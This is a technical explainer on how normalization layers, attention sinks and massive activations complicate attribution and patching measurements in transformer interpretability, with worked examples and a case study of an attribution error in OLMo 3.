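# How normalization layers, attention sinks and massive activations mislead transformer interpretability

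## What normalization does, and the measurements it affects

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes one of the main approaches as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Much of this work concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, and much of it depends on measuring how far each part matters to a given output. These measurements would be fairly simple if the parts' contributions added up to the output. The contributions do add up through most of the transformer, but normalization complicates the measurements. This small operation recurs throughout the network and divides each vector of internal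 values by that vector's own size.

### The residual stream and the logits

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and from then on keeps one running vector at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any one position the final vector is a plain sum:

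$$x = e + \sum_{l} (a_l + m_l)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the $l$-th attention layer and the $l$-th MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built much of the field's vocabulary on this observation in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

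An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. A head moves information between positions. To update a position, it assigns positive weights that sum to 1 to that position and all earlier ones. It then uses these weights to average what it extracts from the vectors at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a list of neuron values, typically four times as long as the stream vector, passes each value through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. A component is anything that adds a vector to the stream, such as a whole MLP layer, a head, a single neuron or the embedding.

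After the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a logit, the model's raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Each token has its own direction $u$ in the unembedding, and its logit is the dot product of $u$ with the normalized final vector. Without the normalization, the logit would split exactly into $u \cdot e$ plus one term $u \cdot a_l$ or $u \cdot m_l$ for every layer, so each component's contribution would be unambiguous.

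### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two versions of the operation are in common use. The older is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}$$

so $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's coordinates and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are vectors that the model learns in training and then applies unchanged to every token, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, leaves out the mean and the bias:

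$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

In practice, code also adds a constant of about $10^{-5}$ under the root to avoid dividing by zero. GPT-2, the small OpenAI model used in much interpretability work, has LayerNorm. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

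The denominator, $\sigma$ or $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, is the normalization scale. The model computes it separately for each vector, so it differs across tokens and layers.

With gain 1, RMSNorm removes a vector's length and keeps its direction. For example, the mean of the squares of (7, 1) is (49 + 1)/2 = 25, so the root mean square is 5 and RMSNorm returns (1.4, 0.2). Doubling the vector to (14, 2) doubles the root mean square to 10, so RMSNorm returns (1.4, 0.2) again.

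Next suppose that (7, 1) is the sum of two components' outputs, (4, 4) from component A and (3, −3) from component B. Normalized separately, A's output becomes (1, 1) and B's becomes (1, −1). These add up to (2, 0), which differs from (1.4, 0.2) in both length and direction. Normalizing a sum gives a different answer from summing the normalized parts, and this difference causes most of the distortions that interpretability researchers have found in their measurements.

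The obvious fix is to divide both parts by the scale of the whole, which researchers call freezing the scale. Dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0.8) for A and (0.6, −0.6) for B, and these do sum to (1.4, 0.2). But the 5 depends on both A and B. Without B, the scale drops to 4 and A's share of the result rises from (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 1), although A's own output is unchanged. B was therefore reducing A's contribution, an effect that frozen-scale shares leave out.

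### The geometric picture

Dividing a vector by its root mean square makes its length $\sqrt{d}$, whatever it was before. Before applying the gain, RMSNorm therefore puts every vector on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ around the origin without changing its direction. In the example, the sphere is a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$, and (1.4, 0.2) lies on it, since 1.96 + 0.04 = 2.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean before rescaling. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that this removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). The result lies in a flat space with one dimension fewer, and LayerNorm projects it onto the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ in that space. RMSNorm's sphere therefore has $d-1$ dimensions and LayerNorm's has $d-2$ (Zhang, Su and colleagues, *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, 2026). With two coordinates, LayerNorm's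 sphere has dimension zero and consists of only two points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). LayerNorm sends (7, 1) to the first, and it sends every other vector to one of the two unless its coordinates are equal, in which case the formula would divide by zero. Real models have enough coordinates that losing one dimension hardly matters.

The gain then scales each axis by a different factor, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. Gains normally start at 1, so the shape is exactly a sphere only at the beginning of training.

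*Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a write-up from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that normalization bends lines and planes even though it keeps each vector's direction. For example, the points (−7, 1), (1, 1) and (7, 1) lie on a straight line, but RMSNorm maps them to (−1.4, 0.2), (1, 1) and (1.4, 0.2), which lie on an arc. The first coordinate goes from −7, 1, 7 to −1.4, 1, 1.4, which follows the flattened S-shape of a typical activation function. Conjecture also trained small networks with normalization as the only nonlinearity, and they learned to separate interleaved spirals and classify handwritten digits. Normalization can therefore do real computation, but these toy networks can't show how much of a large language model's computation happens this way.

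### Why the layers exist, and what remains after folding

Networks use normalization layers because they make training faster and more stable. Ba and colleagues were thinking mainly of recurrent networks, in which the inputs to a layer tend to grow or shrink at every time step until the gradients that drive learning explode or vanish. Fixing the size of the vector prevents this, and in their experiments it cut training time substantially. Zhang and Sennrich guessed that the benefit came from the rescaling and that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. Their RMSNorm models performed about as well as LayerNorm models and ran between 7% and 64% faster. Why normalization helps is less settled, because the original explanation, based on shifting input distributions, now has rivals.

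*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) links stability to the fact that a normalized vector lies on a fixed ellipsoid, so it can't grow without bound. This limit applies only to the normalization layer's output. In the usual arrangement, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) writes as $y = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$, each layer works from a normalized copy of the residual stream, while the stream stays unnormalized and can keep growing with depth.

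For someone analysing a finished model, most of the LayerNorm formula is no obstacle. Suppose the next operation multiplies by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Write $D_\gamma$ for the diagonal matrix that holds the gain and $P$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean. Then

$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\big(W D_\gamma P\big)\,x + \big(b + W\beta\big)$$

Both brackets are constants once training is over, so an analyst can compute them in advance and use them as the new weights and bias, with no need to handle the gain, the bias and the mean separately. This is called folding, and interpretability software does it routinely. The mean subtraction can also be folded into the layers that feed the normalization. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives the condition for this, which is roughly that everything upstream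 can be made to produce vectors with mean zero. LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide such vectors by the same number.

The factor $1/\sigma(x)$ can't be folded into the neighbouring weights because it depends on $x$. Batch normalization, by contrast, uses fixed averages after training, so it folds in completely. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of most of their analysis because, as they correctly say, it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". They treat the remaining factor as a reweighting of all the paths through a given normalization layer, and concede that paths through different layers are then no longer easy to compare.

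Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, lists three problems that normalization causes for interpretability. A direction in the residual stream doesn't translate directly into a change in the logits. An analyst can't separate a model cleanly into paths without approximating the normalization. It was also unclear whether the division in LayerNorm itself does something important.

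### Three kinds of measurement and two kinds of effect

Researchers can estimate how much a component matters by decomposing the output. The final vector is a sum, so they apply the unembedding to each term to get its contribution to a logit. The standard form of this method is direct logit attribution. The contributions are meaningful only if the terms still add up after the final normalization, so researchers hold the normalization scale fixed.

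Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated input. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a second, chosen run of the model. In both cases, researchers run the rest of the model with the altered value and compare outputs. The altered vector usually has a different size, so every later normalization at that position divides by a different number, and the intervention affects components the researchers didn't intend to change.

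The easiest way to look for the neurons, coordinates or heads that matter most is to rank them by the size of their activations or attention weights. Normalization makes this unreliable, because the effect of adding a vector to the residual stream depends on how large the stream already is. If a component adds (−6, 6) to a stream at (7, 1), the normalized vector changes from (1.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 1.4). If it adds the same (−6, 6) to (70, 10), the normalized vector changes only from (1.4, 0.2) to about (1.37, 0.34). An MLP layer that normalizes its input computes the same output from (7, 1) as from (70, 10), because both normalize to the same vector. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness" and points out that a layer's contribution may be too small to matter where the stream is large.

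Decomposition and intervention also measure different quantities. Decomposing a logit gives a component's direct effect, which is the change it makes to the output without passing through any later component. Ablating the component and recomputing the later layers gives its total effect, which is the change by all routes. Ignoring normalization, suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and a later MLP layer, whose input includes the head's output, subtracts 1 in response. The head's direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 2.

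The gap can be large. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both quantities for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that asked for facts. They expected ablation to show the larger effect, since it removes a layer's own contribution and may also break later layers. But ablation showed the smaller effect for most prompts and layers, and the two measures correlated poorly outside the late layers. They attribute the mismatch to later layers, whose outputs change in a way that offsets the ablation.

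Definitions vary here, and it's easy to trip over them. McGrath and colleagues freeze the final normalization scale and call what they get the direct effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, recompute the scale with the component gone:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)\,W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)\,W_U$$

where $r$ is the final residual stream, $c$ the component's output and $W_U$ the unembedding. They treat the frozen version as an approximation to this. For a token whose unembedding direction is the first coordinate, component B from the earlier example has a frozen-scale effect of 0.6 and a recomputed one of 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. The recomputed definition is the better one to hold on to, because a model really would divide by a different number if the component were missing.

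The word "indirect" causes similar confusion. McGrath and colleagues use a component's "indirect effect" to mean its effect on the output through later components. Statisticians who study mediation use the term for the part of the input's effect on the output that passes through the component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) uses the statisticians' definition, so the same number, apart from its sign, can be a component's "total effect" in an interpretability paper and a "natural indirect effect" in this one. The procedure for computing that number has at least three names: activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention.

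Two related phenomena make the vectors in a model differ greatly in size, which makes these effects worse. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. A massive activation is a value orders of magnitude larger than the rest, found in one of a few fixed coordinates at a few tokens. In a stream of 1,024 coordinates, a single value of 1,000 pushes the root mean square above 31. RMSNorm then reduces a coordinate of 1 at that token to about 0.03, while the same coordinate stays at about 1 at a neighbouring token where all the coordinates are around 1.

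## Checking where a model normalizes and whether its parts add up

Splitting the residual stream into a sum of parts works only if the parts are the vectors the model added to it. Llama adds each layer's raw output to the stream, but OLMo 2 normalizes the output first, so an analyst who overlooks this step will sum the wrong vectors. It therefore helps to find out where the model normalizes, and to test whether the parts sum to the residual stream, before decomposing anything.

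### Where the normalization sits

Call an attention layer or an MLP layer a block, and write $F$ for what it computes and $x$ for the stream at its input. Four arrangements matter here:

| Placement | Stream after the block | What the block adds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $\mathrm{Norm}(x + F(x))$ | raw output, then everything is rescaled | the original 2017 transformer |
| Pre-norm | $x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ | raw output | GPT-2, Llama, Qwen |
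| Reordered norm | $x + \mathrm{Norm}(F(x))$ | normalized output | OLMo 2 and 3 |
| Norms on both sides | $x + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$ | normalized output | Gemma 2, 3 and 4 |

Under post-norm, every normalization rescales everything written to the stream before it, so the stream isn't a plain sum. Pre-norm avoids this, and interpretability methods usually assume a pre-norm model. For example, in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trace features through a small transformer trained on the board game Othello by summing what earlier blocks wrote, and they say they consider only pre-norm models.

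Developers began normalizing outputs to make training more stable. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the variance of the residual stream in pre-norm models can grow exponentially with depth as training proceeds, because nothing limits the size of a block's output. When both the input and output of each block are normalized, each block adds a roughly constant amount of variance, so growth is closer to linear. The OLMo developers at Ai2, a non-profit research institute, wanted to stop the spikes in training loss that they had seen with their previous model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that neither moving the normalization to the output nor adding QK-norm gave good results alone, but together they cut the share of extreme values in the gradient's size from 0.108% to 0.069%.

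QK-norm applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine a head's attention weights. It therefore affects those weights but doesn't normalize the head's output before that output is added to the stream. QK-norm often accompanies output normalization, and *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) warns that training can diverge when a model normalizes after the block but lacks QK-norm. But pre-norm models such as Qwen3 also use QK-norm, so finding it in a configuration file doesn't show where the model's other normalization layers are.

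The placement of the norm changes what each head contributes. Suppose components A and B from the earlier example are the two heads of one attention layer. A pre-norm model adds their raw sum, (7, 1), to the stream, while a reordered-norm model with gain 1 adds the normalized sum, (1.4, 0.2). In the reordered-norm model the heads share a divisor, so the size of A's contribution depends on B's output even though the two heads run in parallel.

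Unequal gains also change the direction. With a gain of (0.5, 2), the layer adds (0.7, 0.4), whose second coordinate is four sevenths of the first instead of one seventh. So a head whose raw output has only a small component along some direction can add a large one to the stream, or the reverse.

Unlike a pre-norm model, OLMo 2 does not normalize the block's input, so its MLP layers can respond differently to streams of (7, 1) and (70, 10), which differ only in scale.

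### Which models use which placement

A model's family name doesn't reliably show where it normalizes. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) records that Gemma 1 was pre-norm, while Gemma 2, 3 and 4 normalize both before and after each sublayer. The OLMo model that Ai2 released in April 2024 was also pre-norm, but OLMo 2 normalizes each sublayer's output. *Olmo 3* (2025) again lists output normalization, together with QK-norm.

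Qwen models have kept pre-norm RMSNorm through Qwen3.5, although much else in them has changed. In the configuration that *ArchSpace* (2026) gives, three of every four layers replace ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory of the text. Code that splits an attention layer into ordinary heads would cover only the remaining quarter of the layers.

Claims about where a model normalizes need checking even when they come from research papers. Kim and colleagues put OLMo 2 in the same class as Gemma 2, with norms on both the input and the output. But the formulas in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, written by the team that built the model, have no norm on the input. An analyst who followed the classification would look for an input gain that OLMo 2 doesn't have.

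Code ancestry doesn't reliably show where a model normalizes either. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) found that 47 architectures in the Hugging Face transformers library, the most widely used collection of reference code for open models, take at least one core block from Llama's code. Qwen3's attention code differs from Llama's mainly by a few lines for QK-norm, which don't change where the block's normalization sits. OLMo 2's code is also a variant of Llama's, but it moves the normalization from the input of each block to the output.

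The reliable way to check where a model normalizes is to read the few lines of code where a layer adds its blocks' outputs to the residual stream. Variable names can mislead. For example, `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the MLP's input in the library's Llama code, but the attention output in OLMo 2. The name `post_feedforward_layernorm` is a better sign that a model normalizes block outputs, since that layer normalizes the MLP's output before it is added to the stream.

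### What folding can absorb

When the normalization comes before a block, an analyst can fold most of it into the weights, as the formula $W D_\gamma P$ showed. There are three steps:

1. Multiply the gain into every matrix that reads the normalized vector, and the bias, if there is one, into the constant term that follows. The matrices in question are the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer, the input matrices of an MLP layer, and, after the last layer, the unembedding.
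2. For LayerNorm, remove the mean from the embedding and from every matrix and bias that writes to the stream. The stream then always has mean zero, so there is nothing left to subtract. This step is wrong for RMSNorm, which keeps the mean.
3. Leave the division in place and read its value from the run under analysis.

None of this changes the model's predictions, but it does change the numbers an analyst sees inside the model, and some tools do it automatically. By default, TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, folds the normalization gain into the weights that follow, including the final normalization's gain into the unembedding. By default it also centres the unembedding and, where the model allows it, the weights that write to the stream. Centring the unembedding shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change.

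Hollowell (2026) switched all of this off for Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, so that the residual stream and the unembedding matched the released weights. Hollowell then had to apply the final normalization layer's gain explicitly to read directions in the residual stream as vocabulary.

Folded and unfolded weights both work if the analyst knows which the library has loaded. Applying the gain by hand to a folded model counts it twice, and leaving it out of an unfolded model drops it. Some of the final gains in Gemma 2 27B reach about 82, so either mistake would be large. Gemma also stores each gain as a number $w$ and multiplies by $1 + w$, so a stored zero means a gain of 1, and reading that zero as the gain would erase the coordinate.

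Folding fails when the normalization comes after a block. The gain then acts after the division, just before the result is added to the stream and mixes with everything else, so no single downstream matrix can absorb it. Moving the gain upstream into the block's own output matrix also fails, because the division would then use the root mean square of the scaled output instead of the raw output. The layer above, with raw output (7, 1) and gain (0.5, 2), adds (0.7, 0.4) to the stream. Applying the gain first gives (3.5, 2), whose root mean square is about 2.85, and dividing by that gives about (1.23, 0.70), which has the right direction but is about 75% too long.

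What does work is to fold separately at each token. Once the run is over, the root mean square is just a number, and RMSNorm amounts to multiplying each coordinate by a constant:

$$g = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(y^2) + \epsilon}}$$

Here $y$ is the raw output of the whole block and $\epsilon$ is the usual small constant under the root. Multiplying each head's raw output by $g$, coordinate by coordinate, gives pieces that sum exactly to what the layer added. The mean has to be computed from the combined output of all the heads, because separately normalized heads wouldn't add up to that total.

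### The OLMo-3 overshoot

The size of the error from skipping this step is known from one case, which Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*. The goal was to find which components make OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. The analysis used a refusal direction $r$, the average activation on requests the model refuses minus the average on requests it complies with. All measurements were taken at a marker token just before the model's reply begins.

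Reblitz-Richardson projected every head's output, every MLP layer's output and the embedding onto $r$, summed the projections up to the layer under study, and divided by the projection of the actual stream there:

$$R = \frac{r \cdot e + \sum_l \left( \sum_h r \cdot a_{l,h} + r \cdot m_l \right)}{r \cdot x}$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$. Since the stream is the sum of these pieces, $R$ should be 1. It came out at 3.05.

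The calculation had used the raw outputs, but OLMo 3 normalizes them before adding them to the residual stream. On balance, the raw outputs were much larger than the normalized ones. Multiplying each piece by its layer's $g$ brought $R$ to 0.9999. The companion paper, Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), reports a cross-check on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama is a pre-norm model, so its raw outputs need no such correction, and they gave an $R$ of 1.0008.

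The correction also raised the MLP layers' share of the write onto the refusal direction from 0.23 to 0.384. If both figures are fractions of the summed write, the MLP layers' total fell from about 0.70 to 0.38 times the true write, while the total for everything else, mostly attention, fell from about 2.35 to 0.62 times. The raw outputs would then have overstated the MLP layers' contribution by a factor of 1.8 and the rest by a factor of 3.8. An analyst using the raw outputs would have overestimated attention's relative role in refusal.

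The programme already had a test for this sort of problem, but the wrong number passed because the test only required $R$ to be at least 0.90. That threshold catches missing pieces but not pieces that are too large. Reblitz-Richardson replaced the test with one that accepts only values between 0.90 and 1.10.

The correction did not change the refusal study's main causal result, because that result came from patching activations and running the real model, normalization included. Only the tables of individual heads needed replacing. The corrected tables show refusal-specific writing spread across many heads. The ten strongest account for 45% of the study's measure of it, and reaching 80% takes 67 heads.

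This evidence is thin, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, because it comes from one model, one direction and one author's research programme. It doesn't justify applying the factor of three to other models, or even to other directions in this one. If a block's raw output were smaller than its normalized output, the result would be an undershoot instead. It is much more certain that some correction is needed, because that follows from the architecture. The same reasoning applies to Gemma 2, 3 and 4, which also normalize outputs, but the study included no Gemma model, and the error there could be larger or smaller.

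### What a sum of 1 can and can't establish

A correct attribution has to pass the test because projection onto a direction is linear. If the listed vectors are the ones the model added to the residual stream, their projections must sum to the stream's projection, up to rounding. A larger gap means the list has a missing, duplicated or wrongly scaled entry.

Passing is weaker evidence, because incorrect contributions can also sum to the right total. Suppose an attention layer's raw output projects to 6 and an MLP layer's to 2, and the model's output normalization multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. The true contributions are 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1. The raw projections sum to 8, so the two-sided test rejects them. But an analyst who assumed a uniform error and divided both by 8 would get 0.75 and 0.25. These also sum to 1 and pass, although they overstate attention's contribution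 by a quarter and understate the MLP's by more than a third.

Applying the same shortcut to OLMo 3, by dividing every raw contribution by 3.05, would have made the total exactly right but left the MLP share at the wrong value of 0.23.

Checking each block separately closes this gap. The change in the stream across a block is exactly what the block added, so an analyst can compare that vector with the sum of the pieces attributed to the block. In the example, the stream moves by 0.6 at the attention layer, which shows that the 0.75 is wrong. Comparing whole vectors also catches errors that don't show up along the chosen direction. It still can't detect swapped labels between two heads in the same layer.

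A tolerance of 10% either way would accept an attribution that omits a component worth 8% of the total, which is more than most single heads are likely to contribute when the write is spread over dozens of them. The correct sums for OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 were both within 0.1% of 1, so a much narrower tolerance looks practical, at least when the total isn't close to zero. When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by the small total magnifies even rounding errors, so it is better to check the absolute difference.

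## Finding massive activations and attention sinks

Some token positions need separate treatment even when the parts sum correctly. In most language models, the first token's residual stream is far larger than any other token's, and most heads put much of their attention on that token. Both anomalies are easy to detect, but researchers disagree about why they occur together.

### The original observations

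A score is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key. A softmax turns a head's scores into attention weights, which the head uses to average vectors called values. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted to run models on endless text, which requires discarding old keys and values to save memory. When they kept only those of the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B predicted text very badly, with a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book (lower is better). Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 reduced the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with newlines raised it only to 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

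"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" gave the name attention sinks to initial tokens that receive heavy attention even when their meaning isn't relevant, and traced them to the softmax. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant to the head, its attention still has to go somewhere. Every later token can attend to the first one, so training easily settles on it.

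The same arithmetic explains the collapse. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the first token's score is 8 higher than each of the others. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, the first token gets 2,981/(2,981 + 99), or 97% of the attention. If the model discards that token, the remaining weights must sum to 1, so each grows about 31-fold.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found the companion phenomenon in the residual stream. On a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B were enormous, and they always sat in the same two coordinates. Other models had the same pattern in different places:

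| Model | Largest value | Median magnitude | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first period or newline |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" |

The values of massive activations barely depend on the input text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Fixing massive activations at their averages did not hurt the model's performance, but setting them to zero ruined it. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore compare them to a bias, a constant that a model adds regardless of its input.

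Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. Using an existing definition, Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of these coordinates held massive activations.

### Detecting them in a given model

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* counts a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. An analyst has to apply this test to the residual stream, because after RMSNorm with gain 1 no coordinate's magnitude can exceed $\sqrt{d}$. In a model with 4,096 coordinates that limit is 64, below the threshold of 100, so the test would find nothing. The analyst also has to check the middle layers, because in Llama 2 7B the massive activations appear in the second layer's output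 and shrink again just before the end.

The fixed thresholds don't suit small models, which show the same pattern at lower values, so McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) use a relative test in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. They find the layer where the ratio of the largest to the median magnitude at the sink token is highest, and take the largest coordinate there. This ratio is a poor guide to growth during training. If the largest value falls from 1,000 to 800 while the median falls from 1 to 0.5, the ratio rises from 1,000 to 1,600. McClendon and colleagues saw the ratio and the largest value diverge like this in their own runs.

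Coordinates found in one checkpoint don't carry over to another, even for the same architecture. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. The top three coordinates at the sink were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Within a single trained model, the coordinates stay the same from text to text.

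For sinks, the usual measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they average the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and all later tokens:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}$$

Here $A_{i,k}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $k$, and $T$ is the length of the text. A head counts as having a sink at the first token if $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.3, and the model's score is the share of its heads that have such a sink. On texts of 64 tokens, the score was 99% for Llama 3 8B, 92% for Llama 2 7B and 77% for GPT-2 XL.

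Text length strongly affects $\alpha_1$. The first token can attend only to itself, so it always contributes a 1 to the average. A head that spread its attention evenly over every visible token would have an $\alpha_1$ of 0.46 on a five-token text, 0.29 on ten tokens and 0.07 on 64. On very short prompts, a head can therefore exceed a threshold of 0.3 without favoring the first token. Some papers report the average of $\alpha_1$ over heads instead of the share of heads above a threshold. If every head scored 0.29, the average would be 0.29, but the share above 0.3 would be zero.

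The choice of text matters less, unless the text is a single repeated token. Random tokens still gave Llama 3 8B a score of 91%, but repeating one token 64 times gave 0% in the Llama and Mistral models. These models have no separate embedding for each position, so every copy of the token has the same residual stream and the same massive activations, and attention spreads over all the copies.

High attention to a token doesn't by itself show that the attention serves no purpose. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a small network trained on a task in which one token held information that the others needed. Both of the network's layers sent more than 90% of their attention to that token, and diverting the attention raised the error. The practical test in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) is to look for tokens that have both a high attention weight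 and a short value vector.

### How a sink forms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process through Llama and Qwen models, which are pre-norm. It begins with the first token, which can attend only to itself. Every head therefore gives it a weight of 1, and each attention layer multiplies its normalized vector by a fixed matrix. In the early layers this pushes the vector towards a particular direction, almost regardless of which token it is. Depending on the model, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Periods and newlines can end up in a similar state because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

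An early MLP layer then turns this direction into a huge value. Llama and Qwen use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two linear projections of the input, one of which first passes through a function called SiLU. SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero. If the input along the trigger direction doubles, both projections roughly double and their product roughly quadruples. The MLP writes the result into a few coordinates of the residual stream.

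Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the trigger to a single coordinate of this MLP's normalized input in each of six models. In Llama-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894. In one example, its value at the first token was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the MLP random vectors, the output had massive activations if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in either of two other coordinates they tried.

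They dispute the earlier derivation's assumption that SiLU passes its whole input through almost unchanged, which was roughly true in only one of their six models. In their own derivation, SiLU blocks the negative inputs, and the output still grows with the square of the trigger.

The normalization layer before the MLP can also contribute to the jump in activation size. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) locates this jump in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. The normalization layer's learned gain there enlarges the first token's vector much more than the other tokens' vectors, and the MLP then amplifies it further. In Phi-2 and OPT, massive activations instead build up gradually over many layers, as *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes.

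Massive activations don't require SwiGLU either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with no MLP layers, and its largest activation still reached 637, compared with 3,818 in their standard model.

The huge value stays in the stream because later layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel it by adding almost exactly the opposite value. The final stream at the first token is therefore ordinary in size, although it is the sum of terms that include enormous values of opposite sign.

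In between, every attention layer sees a normalized copy. Take a stream with 4,096 coordinates, one of them equal to 1,000 and the other 4,095 equal to 1:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1000^2 + 4095 \times 1^2}{4096}} \approx 15.7$$

RMSNorm with gain 1 divides every coordinate by about 16, so the ordinary coordinates fall from 1 to 0.064 and the outlier falls to about 64. The outlier accounts for 99.6% of the vector's squared length. Another token with the same outlier would normalize to nearly the same vector, even if all its other coordinates were different. Real models usually have two or three massive coordinates, but these keep nearly fixed proportions, so the normalized vector is still nearly constant.

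A head's key for this token is a fixed matrix times a nearly constant vector, so the key is nearly constant too. In many heads, training makes other tokens' queries point towards it. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is shorter than other keys but receives more attention because its angle to the queries is smaller. The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a query of length 10, a key of length 2 at a cosine of 0.8 gives 16, while a key of length 10 at a cosine of −0.1 gives −10.

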